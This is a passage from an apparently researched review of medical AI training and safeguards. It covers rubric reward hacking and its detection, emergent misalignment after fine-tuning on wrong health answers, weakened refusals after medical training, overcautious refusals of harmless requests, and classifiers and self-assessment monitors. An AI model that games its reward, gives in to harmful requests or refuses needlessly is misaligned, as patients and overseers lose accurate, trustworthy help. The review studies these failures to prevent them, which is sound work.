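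Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to summing the scores. The second paper's own results suggest that both matter. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 when the sum was kept but one criterion was added, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. That gain was almost as large as the one from regrouping. Combining this criterion with ProRubric gave 43.1. Some improvement was likely because the added criterion closely resembles what the test measures, but the gain also shows how much the original rubrics had left out.

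None of these rewards raised appropriateness to the level of the paper's fine-tuned baseline, which also matched ProRubric on coverage. However, the baseline's scores on medical exam questions fell, while ProRubric's hardly dropped. Reinforcement learning was therefore not clearly better for these medical conversations.

### Other remedies and their costs

The most direct way to reduce false credits is to use a stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, this cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the seven-point scale. But a stronger judge costs much more to run, and during training it must grade every sampled answer on every criterion.

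Stopping training early can keep a model's answers from getting worse, if the developer can tell when to stop. The training judge's score can't show this, because under the weak judge it rose almost to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and software compares how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. Across their four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

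However, the measure doesn't detect missing criteria. Under the strong judge, it kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps, so a developer would have had to stop almost immediately. With a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model (β = 0.04), the weighted sum kept appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4. ProRubric with a milder penalty (β = 0.01) gave a better compromise, with 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage.

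Another option is to search the training logs for suspicious changes. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares early and late answers without access to the planted bonus. In five of six runs, its best version placed the start of the reward hacking within 16 steps of the reference point, and in the sixth it was 82 steps late. Each run had only one planted bias, while a real judge may have several. On HealthBench, the model began exploiting the bonus for blessings at step 68 but didn't exploit the one for self-praise until step 460. The model exploited a bias sooner when the favoured feature often appeared in good answers, and such biases are probably also the hardest for a reviewer to notice.

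Length penalties address the most visible symptom, which is longer answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adjusts scores for length on HealthBench and on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models support clinicians' work. OpenAI ran several models at different levels of verbosity to estimate how much length alone raises a score. Answers of 2,000 characters need no adjustment. Each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

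The adjustment can change which model scores higher. Before adjustment, GPT-5.1 led GPT-5 on HealthBench by 64.2 to 63.1. After it, GPT-5 led by 57.7 to 50.9, because GPT-5.1's answers were much longer. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 dropped from 57.2 to 51.8 but stayed ahead of GPT-5.4, which dropped from 51.9 to 48.1.

Deducting points for length makes comparisons between models fairer, but the formula deducts as much for useful text as for padding. An asthma answer would gain points by leaving out what to do until the ambulance arrives, unless the rubric gave more points for that advice than the formula deducted. Halving the length limit in training made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1.

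Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, reward an answer for what it covers and for how little it wastes. Their method, FORK, splits an answer into units of about one sentence. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct, and recall is the usual weighted share of the rubric. With equal emphasis on both:

reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

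An asthma answer that meets every criterion would score 0.40 if three-quarters of its sentences were unnecessary. A short answer that gives only the referral and the danger signs would score 0.79 if every sentence were necessary and correct.

In a model-graded comparison on medical prompts, the model trained with FORK beat the untrained model 68.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% after ordinary rubric training. Coverage was similar. FORK requires more judging, and the judge's decisions about which sentences were necessary agreed only moderately with those of stronger models. FORK also doesn't make the referral essential, so a concise answer that met the other four asthma criteria could still score 0.67 if the judge missed that the answer's advice to wait was wrong.

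*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model can't keep exploiting the same criteria. Removing 30 to 50% of the criteria worked best. But if the asthma referral were among those removed, the dangerous answer that met the other four criteria would get a perfect score for that step. Developers who use this method in medicine should exempt critical criteria from removal. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

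Clinicians could also check samples during training, but none of these studies tested this. The closest evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who compared their judges with medical experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria. On a measure where 100 is perfect agreement, the weak judge scored 76.3, the strong judge 80.2 and the panel's members 79.7 to 80.9. The weak judge scored close to the others because the answers came from GPT-4 models, which had never been trained against it, so a check before training could miss most of the problem.

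Clinicians would do better to review new credits as training proceeds. If they agreed with the panel, they would find about 20 wrong credits in a sample of 30 from late in the weak-judge run, compared with about 5 under the strong judge, so even a small sample would expose a bad judge. To find missing criteria, clinicians would need to compare the trained model's whole answers with the untrained model's, without seeing the rubric. Several should read each pair, since physicians often disagree about which answer is better.

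## Side effects of safety and medical training on care

Rubric training can make answers so long that readers miss an emergency referral. Teaching a model to protect people in distress may make it worse at supporting therapy, and teaching it medicine may weaken its refusals of harmful requests. If the training data includes wrong medical answers as examples to copy, the model's behavior can get worse far beyond medicine.

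### Why comfort can disrupt therapy

In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the patient describes the traumatic memory in detail to a trained therapist and stays with it while the distress rises. This is meant to teach the patient that the distress is bearable without escaping. The therapist mostly keeps the account going and sometimes asks how strong the distress is. If the therapist says "you are safe here, let's breathe together" at the worst moment, it brings relief by taking the patient away from the memory, which reinforces the avoidance that the treatment tries to end.

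Cognitive restructuring is an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy. The client names an unhelpful thought, the therapist questions it, and they work towards a more balanced one. Giving a crisis number partway through changes the subject and may suggest that the thought is too dangerous to discuss.

In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 250 moments from synthetic prolonged exposure sessions and on 146 cognitive restructuring exercises. They also made 29 harder exercises by adding a mention of distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to ordinary ones. Three LLM judges rated the replies.

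In one scenario, a client relives a car accident, frozen in front of oncoming traffic. The reference reply only asks for a distress rating. Qwen 3.5 122B instead told the client they were safe in the room and started a breathing exercise. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did much the same and added a crisis line. In 49 cases, Gemini also responded to a memory as if it were a current emergency. It told a client recounting a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

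All four models acknowledged feelings well, with average scores of 0.91 to 1.00. The table shows how appropriate their exposure replies were at three levels of severity, and their overall scores on the restructuring exercises.

| Model | Exposure, routine (12 scenarios) | Exposure, near crisis (175) | Exposure, imminent risk (6) | Restructuring, ordinary / with added distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
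| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.96 / 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.93 / 0.74 |

The sharp drop in scores at imminent risk is the most striking result but also the least certain. Each score is based on 18 ratings, from three judges on six scenarios, and another table in the same paper lists Sonnet's score as 0.33 instead of 0.72. The 175 near-crisis scenarios are better evidence, and three of the models did poorly on those too.

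No clinician rated the replies, and the language models used as judges often disagreed about which were appropriate (kappa = 0.27). Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average appropriateness score of 0.52, and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90. Suhas and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 tended to rate the replies as ordinary supportive conversation, while Opus took the therapy into account. Using a judge like GPT-5.4 as a training reward could therefore reinforce the reassurance that disrupts exposure therapy.

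### Did safety training cause these failures?

Suhas and colleagues blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards models for soothing people and directing them to help. That is plausible, but their study doesn't isolate the effect of that training. They compared four finished models that differ in size, training data and many other ways, and didn't test any of them before and after safety training.

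The results also don't point to a single cause. Sonnet scored highest in exposure, yet it was the model that inserted safety messages into 9 of the 29 harder restructuring exercises. Qwen and Gemini often interrupted exposure but were hardly affected in restructuring. GPT-OSS-20B left some exercises unfinished, which the researchers interpret as avoidance of distressing content, though a small model might also fail for technical reasons. The phrase "you are safe" appeared in 34% of the exposure replies from Sonnet and in under 2% of those from GPT-OSS-20B, which scored lowest, so frequent use of the phrase didn't necessarily mean a low score.

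A simpler explanation for some of the failures is that the models don't know how prolonged exposure works, or don't recognise that they are in the middle of it. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to compare two versions of one model that differ only in safety training. OpenAI already has something close to such a pair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, trained without examples of refusing harmful requests. They found that it sometimes suggested suicide to a vulnerable user, so leaving out safety training is not a good remedy.

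### The case for caution when no therapist is present

Prolonged exposure therapy depends on a therapist who has assessed the patient, can see how they are coping and can stop. Someone typing to a chatbot alone at night has no such therapist. A message about a gunman and approaching sirens may look the same whether it describes a memory or the present. Mistaking a memory for an emergency interrupts a painful recollection, but someone may die if the model mistakes an emergency for a memory. A general-purpose chatbot therefore usually risks less harm by erring on the side of caution.

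Even Sonnet's lower score in restructuring is debatable. In the harder exercises, Sonnet typically acknowledged the client's thoughts of self-harm, completed the exercise and then checked on the client's safety. The judges treated this as interference because the instructions allowed crisis resources only in imminent danger. VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test that Bentley and colleagues validated, checks whether chatbots ask about risk and guide people to human help, so the replies that the judges marked down could pass it.

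It would make sense to keep the cautious default for the public and change it only where a clinic's instructions say that a therapist is supervising and explain what the treatment requires. Training a model to stop reassuring people everywhere might make it better for supervised sessions but worse for people using it alone. Suhas and colleagues didn't test whether detailed instructions about exposure would be enough to change the model's behavior.

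### Medical training and earlier refusals

Developers usually make a medical model by further training a general-purpose model on medical questions and texts. This changes the weights that earlier safety training adjusted. If the new examples always reward answering, the model may become less likely to refuse.

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Japanese. It based harmful requests on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association and spread each request over a three-turn conversation that pushed the model to comply. Two LLM judges scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Three people also scored a sample of 327 replies, and their combined scores correlated well with the judges' (0.80).

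In the paper's first version, the median score across 27 models fell from 9.5 on the first turn to 5.0 on the third. In the revised version, which covers 22 models, the third-turn median was 5.5. The decline shows that a model that refuses a single request may give in when the user persists. Although it is often the headline result, it is weak evidence about the effect of medical training because the median pools general and medical models.

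Two medical models scored lower than the general models they came from. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60, and its medical version, II-Medical-8B, scored 4.50. For the 32-billion-parameter versions, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85. Six medical models also did worse in English than in Japanese, so unfamiliarity with Japanese doesn't explain their weakness. But two pairs from one developer are too few to show what medical training does in general.

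*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 such pairs. In its simulation, a language model controls a robot in a patient's room and receives harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Nakao and Takemoto gave 270 of these instructions to 72 models and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response violated medical ethics. The average violation rate was 54.4%.

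Medical training made no significant difference to the violation rate on average (p = 0.451). The mean rate was 3.4 percentage points lower for the medical models, and violations fell in 7 of the 14 pairs. But the UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their general counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion weights and safer at 27 billion.

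The two studies can both be right because they tested different models, and one used persuasion over several turns while the other used direct commands. The effect seems to depend on how developers do the medical training. Han and colleagues' fine-tuning on safe replies suggests that including refusals in the medical data could help. Developers should still repeat the refusal tests after medical training, even if the original model passed them.

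### When wrong answers become examples to copy

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated it with health advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and fine-tuned copies of the model on each set. They then asked the copies 44 questions, many unrelated to health, and looked for malicious, illegal or unethical replies. Only the copies trained on wrong answers gave such replies.

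The same happened in seven other areas of advice and school subjects. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. Clinicians' collections contain many subtle errors, such as the asthma reply.

To find out why this happens, Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that grew stronger after the bad training. One was normally most active on text quoting morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that the model learned many kinds of character in pre-training, and that becoming more like one who gives bad advice is an easy way to fit the new examples. In their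 account, that character also behaves badly elsewhere.

In a mixture of correct and subtly wrong health answers, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause mild misalignment. The internal pattern strengthened at just 5%, when the behavioral tests still found no misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced misalignment. Nobody has shown that false credits in rubric training have this effect, but the possibility is another reason to check the judge.

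The effect varies a lot between models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed bad medical advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat and found negligible misalignment in two models with 8 and 9 billion weights. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, used the same proportions to train a 14-billion-weight model, and 28.5% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping training early usually prevents misalignment, but with medical data the misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task.

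### Reversing the damage

Wang and colleagues also found that a small amount of good data can undo much of the harm. Training on insecure code had made a version of GPT-4o misaligned. Fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misaligned answers, and using 120 correct health answers instead reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.5%.

This is weaker evidence for medicine than it sounds, because the model's original fault was in code. After longer training, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Data from another subject may therefore suppress the broad misbehavior but leave the original fault in place. A medical model could then give polite, harmless answers to general questions and still give bad advice about asthma. Epifano also cites a study by Rao and colleagues in which apparently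 rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers matched the length of the responses.

Epifano worked with medical data directly. He took a mixture of 6,849 bad medical answers and as many ordinary chats, and either deleted some of the bad answers or replaced them with corrections before training:

| Bad answers changed | Misalignment after deleting them | Misalignment after correcting them |
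|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting bad answers leaves a smaller share of them in the dataset than deleting the same number, because the dataset stays the same size. This smaller share can't fully explain why correction worked better. Correcting a quarter of the bad answers gave a better result than deleting half of them, even though it left bad answers as 37.5% of the data rather than 33%. The model evidently learns something from the corrected answers that it doesn't learn from deletion. On new medical questions, correcting a quarter of the bad answers also raised the quality score by 12.9 points more than deleting them.

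Corrections also helped after a model had become misaligned. A short round of training on them reduced misalignment by 12.5 percentage points more than the same amount of training on ordinary chat. Corrected answers to other medical questions worked about as well as corrected answers to the original questions. Standard medical exam tests did not detect the problem, since every model scored within one point of the original even though the judged quality of their advice varied by more than 50 points. Epifano trained each version only three times and relied on LLM judges, but correction also outperformed deletion in a second model and with financial advice.

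### Storing and using failed answers

A collection of clinician-labelled failures consists of wrong medical answers, so it becomes dangerous if a team accidentally trains a model to imitate them. That could happen if an export drops the column marking the answers as wrong, or if someone swaps the preferred and rejected answers in a file of preference pairs. Preference training can still use the wrong answers as long as they stay marked as rejected.

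Teams should therefore store each failed answer with its label and correction, and have the training software reject any wrong answer as a target. Epifano's results suggest that correcting errors in existing training data is better than deleting them. The datasets in these experiments were deliberately bad, far worse than data with an occasional honest mistake. But a faulty export could easily push the share of wrong answers past 25%, and the problem would not show up in exam scores.

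### Testing the harm and the help together

Every fix needs two kinds of test, one for the harm it should remove and one for the help that must survive. The cases in a pair should be as similar as possible except for the fact that changes the right answer. These examples are constructed:

| Change to the model | Test for the harm | Test for the help |
|---|---|---|
| Training on missed asthma emergencies | The reliever has not worked after ten puffs, and the model says to call 999 | The reliever has worked, and the model recommends a same-day appointment |
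| Safety training for people in distress | A user alone is in danger now, and the model directs them to urgent help | A patient recalls past danger with a therapist present, and the model continues the exercise |
| Training to refuse unethical requests | Someone wants a patient's records on a public screen, and the model refuses | The treating nurse needs the same records, and the model provides them |

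To build their test, Nakao and Takemoto had GPT-5.4 rewrite each of the 270 harmful instructions as a harmless one of similar length and structure. The new instruction had to ask the robot for something useful, so GPT-5.4 could not simply add "do not".

Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models with the most violations. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, the smaller MedGemma model refused 96.3% of the harmless versions of the instructions, up from 7.0%, but still committed violations on more than 70% of the harmful ones. Testing only the harmful instructions would not have revealed the increase in unnecessary refusals.

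Across all 72 models, those with fewer violations did not refuse more harmless requests. Within the Claude and Gemini families (seven models each), though, models with fewer violations tended to refuse more of them, with correlations between violation and refusal rates of −0.89 and −0.82. Differences between developers can hide a trade-off that appears when one developer adjusts its own models.

A team should report the results for emergency and non-emergency cases separately and also count how many pairs the model gets entirely right. A model that sends everyone with asthma to hospital passes every emergency case but none of the pairs. A model that gets 90% of each kind right may pass 80% to 90% of the pairs, depending on how often its mistakes fall in the same pair. Testing the same model on the pairs just before and just after a fix gives much better evidence of the fix's effects than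 comparing finished models from different companies.

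## Checks that run around the model

Without changing the model's weights, a developer can also rewrite its instructions, scan conversations for signs of danger, or have a physician read its advice before the patient does.

### Rewriting the prompt for clinical notes

The most detailed clinical evidence on prompts comes from Tortus AI, a company that uses language models to draft clinical notes. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes CREOLA, the platform doctors use to mark errors in the company's notes. The researchers, who all worked for Tortus, ran 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, mostly using GPT-4 to turn transcripts of mock primary care appointments into notes.

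Fifty doctors marked the errors, with two assigned to each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A hallucination was a sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support, and an omission was a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
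|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The percentages look small because they are per sentence, and a note has about 29 sentences. They amount to roughly one major hallucination for every five notes and two major omissions for every three notes. These averages combine results from good and bad prompts, and one experiment used clinician-written notes, so they aren't the error rate of any one product.

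Fabricated facts made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, which contradict something said in the consultation. In the asthma case, a note that the reliever had helped would be a negation. Asgari and colleagues consider negations the most worrying kind because a later reader can't tell which version is true.

Two of the researchers adapted a method from medical device certification to grade harm. It combines how likely an error is with how bad its consequences could be, each on a five-level scale. The consequence level depends on the injury and on how many patients it affects, so one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic". The likelihood levels range from under 1% to over 90%. However, 25 notes are too few to show that an error is rare. An error found in none of the 25 could still occur in up to about 11% of notes (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

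The table shows three comparisons between experiments:

| Change | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed style rules and a new template | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Style rules and fixed headings, for notes in a structured data format | 4 → 3* | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

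*Major and minor hallucinations together.

The first prompt included the warning "Every decision you take is life or death". The revised prompt replaced this with concrete rules, such as including every important symptom the patient denied, listing medicines in a set format and keeping any quantities mentioned. Asgari and colleagues aimed to change one thing at a time, but this revision changed several, so the effect of each rule is unknown.

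Having the model list the facts first and then write the note from that list made every kind of error more common, probably because anything missing or wrong in the list carried over into the note. The team rejected the change. A new template-driven method also increased major hallucinations. Without doctors reading the notes, the team could easily have mistaken either change for an improvement.

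The fall from 4 major hallucinations to 1 could be due to chance. The drop from 61 major omissions to none and the rise from 4 major hallucinations to 25 are far too large for that. But the team compared prompts on the same consultations, so the best prompts may work better on those consultations than on new ones.

Asgari and colleagues also report that the model's notes had fewer errors than human notes, citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human note. Counting minor omissions, the model still left out 3.4 relevant sentences per note with the first improved prompt, not much better than four. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. GPT-4 is an old model, so the error rates are dated, but a team could test a current model in the same way.

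### What a classifier reads and what a flag does

A classifier picks out some conversations for different treatment, whereas a prompt affects all of them. It is usually a small model that learns from labelled examples and gives each new text a score, such as the probability that someone is in danger. The classifier flags any text that scores above a threshold set by the developer.

A classifier can read the user's message, the model's answer or the whole conversation. In the asthma case, a classifier that reads one message at a time could miss the emergency if the danger signs are spread over several messages. The model's answer is easier to check, because it lists the danger signs and then tells him to wait until tomorrow.

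A check on answers still has to look for the right fault. In *Detecting sensitive medical responses in general purpose large language models*, Lopez-Martinez and Bafna (2024) trained classifiers to catch unvetted medical advice given without a referral. They used 4,000 answers from Claude 2, an early model from the AI company Anthropic, labelled for whether each gave medical information and whether it referred the user to a professional. The dangerous asthma answer would pass this check because "See your doctor tomorrow" is a referral.

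A flag can trigger several actions. The mildest is a banner with crisis helplines. The software can also pass the request to another model, as Anthropic does outside health care. When its classifiers block a high-risk cybersecurity or biology request to Claude Fable 5.2, an Opus model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The model can also refuse part of a request, for example by helping a novelist with a scene about a suicidal character while leaving out any method. Finally, the flag can go to a person.

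### Why most flags are false alarms

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of other messages it doesn't flag. When real cases are rare, most flags can be wrong even if both numbers are high.

Suppose 0.05% of messages carry signs of suicidal thinking, in line with OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. A million messages then include 500 real cases. A classifier with 95% sensitivity catches 475 of them and misses 25. With 99% specificity, it also flags 1% of the other 999,500 messages, which is 9,995 false alarms. The share of flags that are real is therefore:

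475 ÷ (475 + 9,995) = 4.5%

A developer can move the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the classifier then misses more cases. In the table below, the middle row shows the classifier just described, and the other two rows show invented settings for the same million messages. The last column is based on a person spending two minutes on each flag.

| Threshold | Sensitivity / specificity | Real cases missed | False alarms | Flags that are real | Review time |
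|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% / 95% | 5 | 49,975 | 1% | 1,682 hours |
| Middle | 95% / 99% | 25 | 9,995 | 4.5% | 349 hours |
| High | 70% / 99.9% | 150 | 1,000 | 26% | 45 hours |

### Matching the threshold to the action

None of these thresholds is right for every purpose. If the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, acting on a flag is worthwhile when:

probability of a real case > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + benefit of acting on a real case)

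If showing a helpline to someone who needs it does 200 times as much good as an unnecessary banner does harm, the threshold should be 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. If mistakenly sending police to someone's home does half as much harm as a justified visit does good, the threshold for sending them should be much higher, at about 33%. People will disagree about these values, but a developer implicitly chooses them by picking a threshold.

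Even a banner has drawbacks. People who see it constantly may stop reading it, and it can appear in the wrong conversations, as researchers found with ChatGPT Health.

On Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, the self-harm classifier triggers a banner automatically. But when a classifier flags a user as possibly under 18, Anthropic has the flag reviewed and disables the account only after confirming the user's age. Without that review, an adult whom the classifier mistook for a child could lose their account.

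When missing a harmful request could be catastrophic, developers may accept many false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the company chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity and that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless requests. Help Net Security reports that blocks fell by about 55% in early testing of the next version, and that Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, the classifiers have improved, because raising the threshold alone would have let more harmful requests through.

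A second, more careful check can reduce the number of false alarms that reach people. If it examines the 10,470 flags from the middle threshold with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about 428 real cases and 500 false alarms remain, so 46% of the remaining flags are real. The second check also misses about 47 real cases that the first one caught. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because a joke about dying could fool both.

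Either a stronger model or the model that held the conversation can do the second check. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does the latter. After each answer, the software adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then gives the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

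The 78% measures agreement with another model, so it doesn't show how many truly harmful conversations the method finds. The priority score is useful because even a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. The flags go to offline review and don't block anything, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

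Anthropic built self-assessment to detect misuse. A medical version could ask the model whether it had just advised someone to wait during an emergency. But a model that missed the emergency when answering may miss it again when checking, and the same problem arises when a model revises its answers using ClinAlign's principles.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

An ordinary classifier learns what counts as dangerous from labelled examples. If clinicians change their minds, for example about whether a question asked on behalf of a friend should trigger a banner, someone has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier.

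Developers give OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model released in 2025, a written policy and the text to check, and the model reasons about whether the text violates the policy. Clinicians can change what counts as a violation by editing the policy. The model's reasoning also shows how it interpreted the policy, which helps clinicians find ambiguous wording.

A policy-reading model is most useful for new or changing problems with few labelled examples. It is slower and needs more computing power than a small classifier, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate. A service could use a small classifier on all its traffic and send only the uncertain cases to the policy-reading model.

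Clinician-labelled failures are still needed, but as test cases. A team can try each draft of the policy on the asthma answer and its matching non-emergency to see whether the verdicts are right. A policy also can't settle questions its writers left open. For example, if it requires replies to be "clear about the limits of AI", the model could apply either Rater A's standard or Rater C's.

### Anthropic's safeguards for self-harm

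Anthropic combines training, standing instructions and a classifier that scans conversations on Claude.ai. The classifier's scope is deliberately wide. Under Anthropic's protocol, it includes users who may be having suicidal thoughts, users who want to help someone else, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. When the classifier flags a conversation, a banner directs the user to helplines in their region. Under the reasoning above, a wide scope is suitable because showing a banner is a mild action.

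Nobody outside the company can check whether the threshold is well chosen, because Anthropic's published description gives neither the classifier's sensitivity nor its false-alarm rate. The detailed figures that Anthropic released in late 2025 are about the models' own answers, tested without the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before every conversation on Claude.ai:

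| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer test conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing real conversations, some of which older models had handled badly | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models look almost equal in the single-message results, but the other two tests show clear differences between them. A check that reads only single messages could miss the same failures that the single-message test misses.

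Later figures are hard to compare with these. *Section 8*, an outside summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 94% on multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. It links the improvement to updated graders, so part of the difference may come from the change in grading. For the same reason, Opus 4.6's 64% doesn't show that it was worse than Opus 4.5.

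Progress has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, reports that responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating Claude.ai's system prompt and planned to correct it in training for later models. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, described that model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

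The system prompt protects only people who use Claude.ai. Other companies build products on the same models through a programming interface and write their own instructions. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with Claude.ai's safety instructions than through the interface with no system prompt. So a clinic that builds its own chatbot can't assume that a fix announced for Claude.ai also applies to that chatbot.

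A working banner also doesn't make the rest of the conversation safe. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, says Claude provides crisis resources when users signal self-harm. It still recommends that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support, because Claude doesn't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone to help.

### Having a physician approve the advice

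The strictest check is to let no advice reach the patient until a physician has approved it. Google's guardrailed AMIE, a research system for medical conversations, works this way:

1. The system interviews the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice.
2. It writes a summary of the case, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient.
3. A physician reviews these, edits them where necessary and decides what the patient receives.

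A physician sees every case, so this check doesn't depend on a classifier. Google tested the system, AMIE, with actors playing patients and compared it with clinicians who were also barred from giving advice while taking the history. The overseeing physicians made better final decisions when AMIE had done the interview. But the comparison put the clinicians at a disadvantage, since they don't normally interview patients without advising them. A study with actors also can't show whether real patients would be safer.

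The physician also depends on the summary. If it leaves out the ten puffs, "see your doctor tomorrow" may look reasonable. Omissions were the more common error in the CREOLA experiments. Physicians may also let errors through, and some doctors in *Editing with AI* admitted doing so with minor ones.

For the man with asthma, waiting for approval would be dangerous, so the system needs a fixed emergency message that it can send without approval. Physician approval also can't cover the general public. If each of ChatGPT Health's 40 million daily users received one piece of advice, and a physician spent a minute reviewing it, the reviews would take about 83,000 physicians working eight-hour shifts. Approval adds much less work in a clinic, where a physician already has to see each patient's case.

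### Run-time fixes compared with training

Run-time fixes are much faster than training. Anthropic updated its system prompt to improve responses about self-harm in a model it had already trained, while the correction in training had to wait for a later model. At the £5 per note that Tortus paid doctors, having two doctors each check the same 25 notes from a new prompt would cost about £250.

Checks that run around the model are also easier to reverse than changes to its weights. If a new prompt causes trouble, the developer can restore the old one. Going back to earlier weights also removes every unrelated improvement made since.

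A classifier changes only the conversations it flags, so it could protect people in crisis without affecting the therapy exercises that safety training may disrupt, provided it can distinguish a crisis from an exercise. The effects of prompts are much harder to predict. For example, Nakao and Takemoto's prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly made the smaller MedGemma model refuse nearly all harmless instructions.

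A classifier's main weakness is that it does nothing when it fails to detect the problem. One trained on messages such as "I can't breathe" might not flag a man who writes only that his inhaler isn't working and that he keeps stopping mid-sentence. Training the language model itself could teach it to recognise emergencies in wordings no one has labelled, but results on how well such training generalises are mixed.

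A sensible first step for the asthma failure is a check that flags any reply that lists danger signs and advises the user to wait. The developer can add this check while preparing the training data, and keep it afterwards to catch cases the training didn't fix. The developer should also test the trained model with the check switched off, because the check could otherwise hide that the training had failed.

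## Release tests, monitoring and controlled updates

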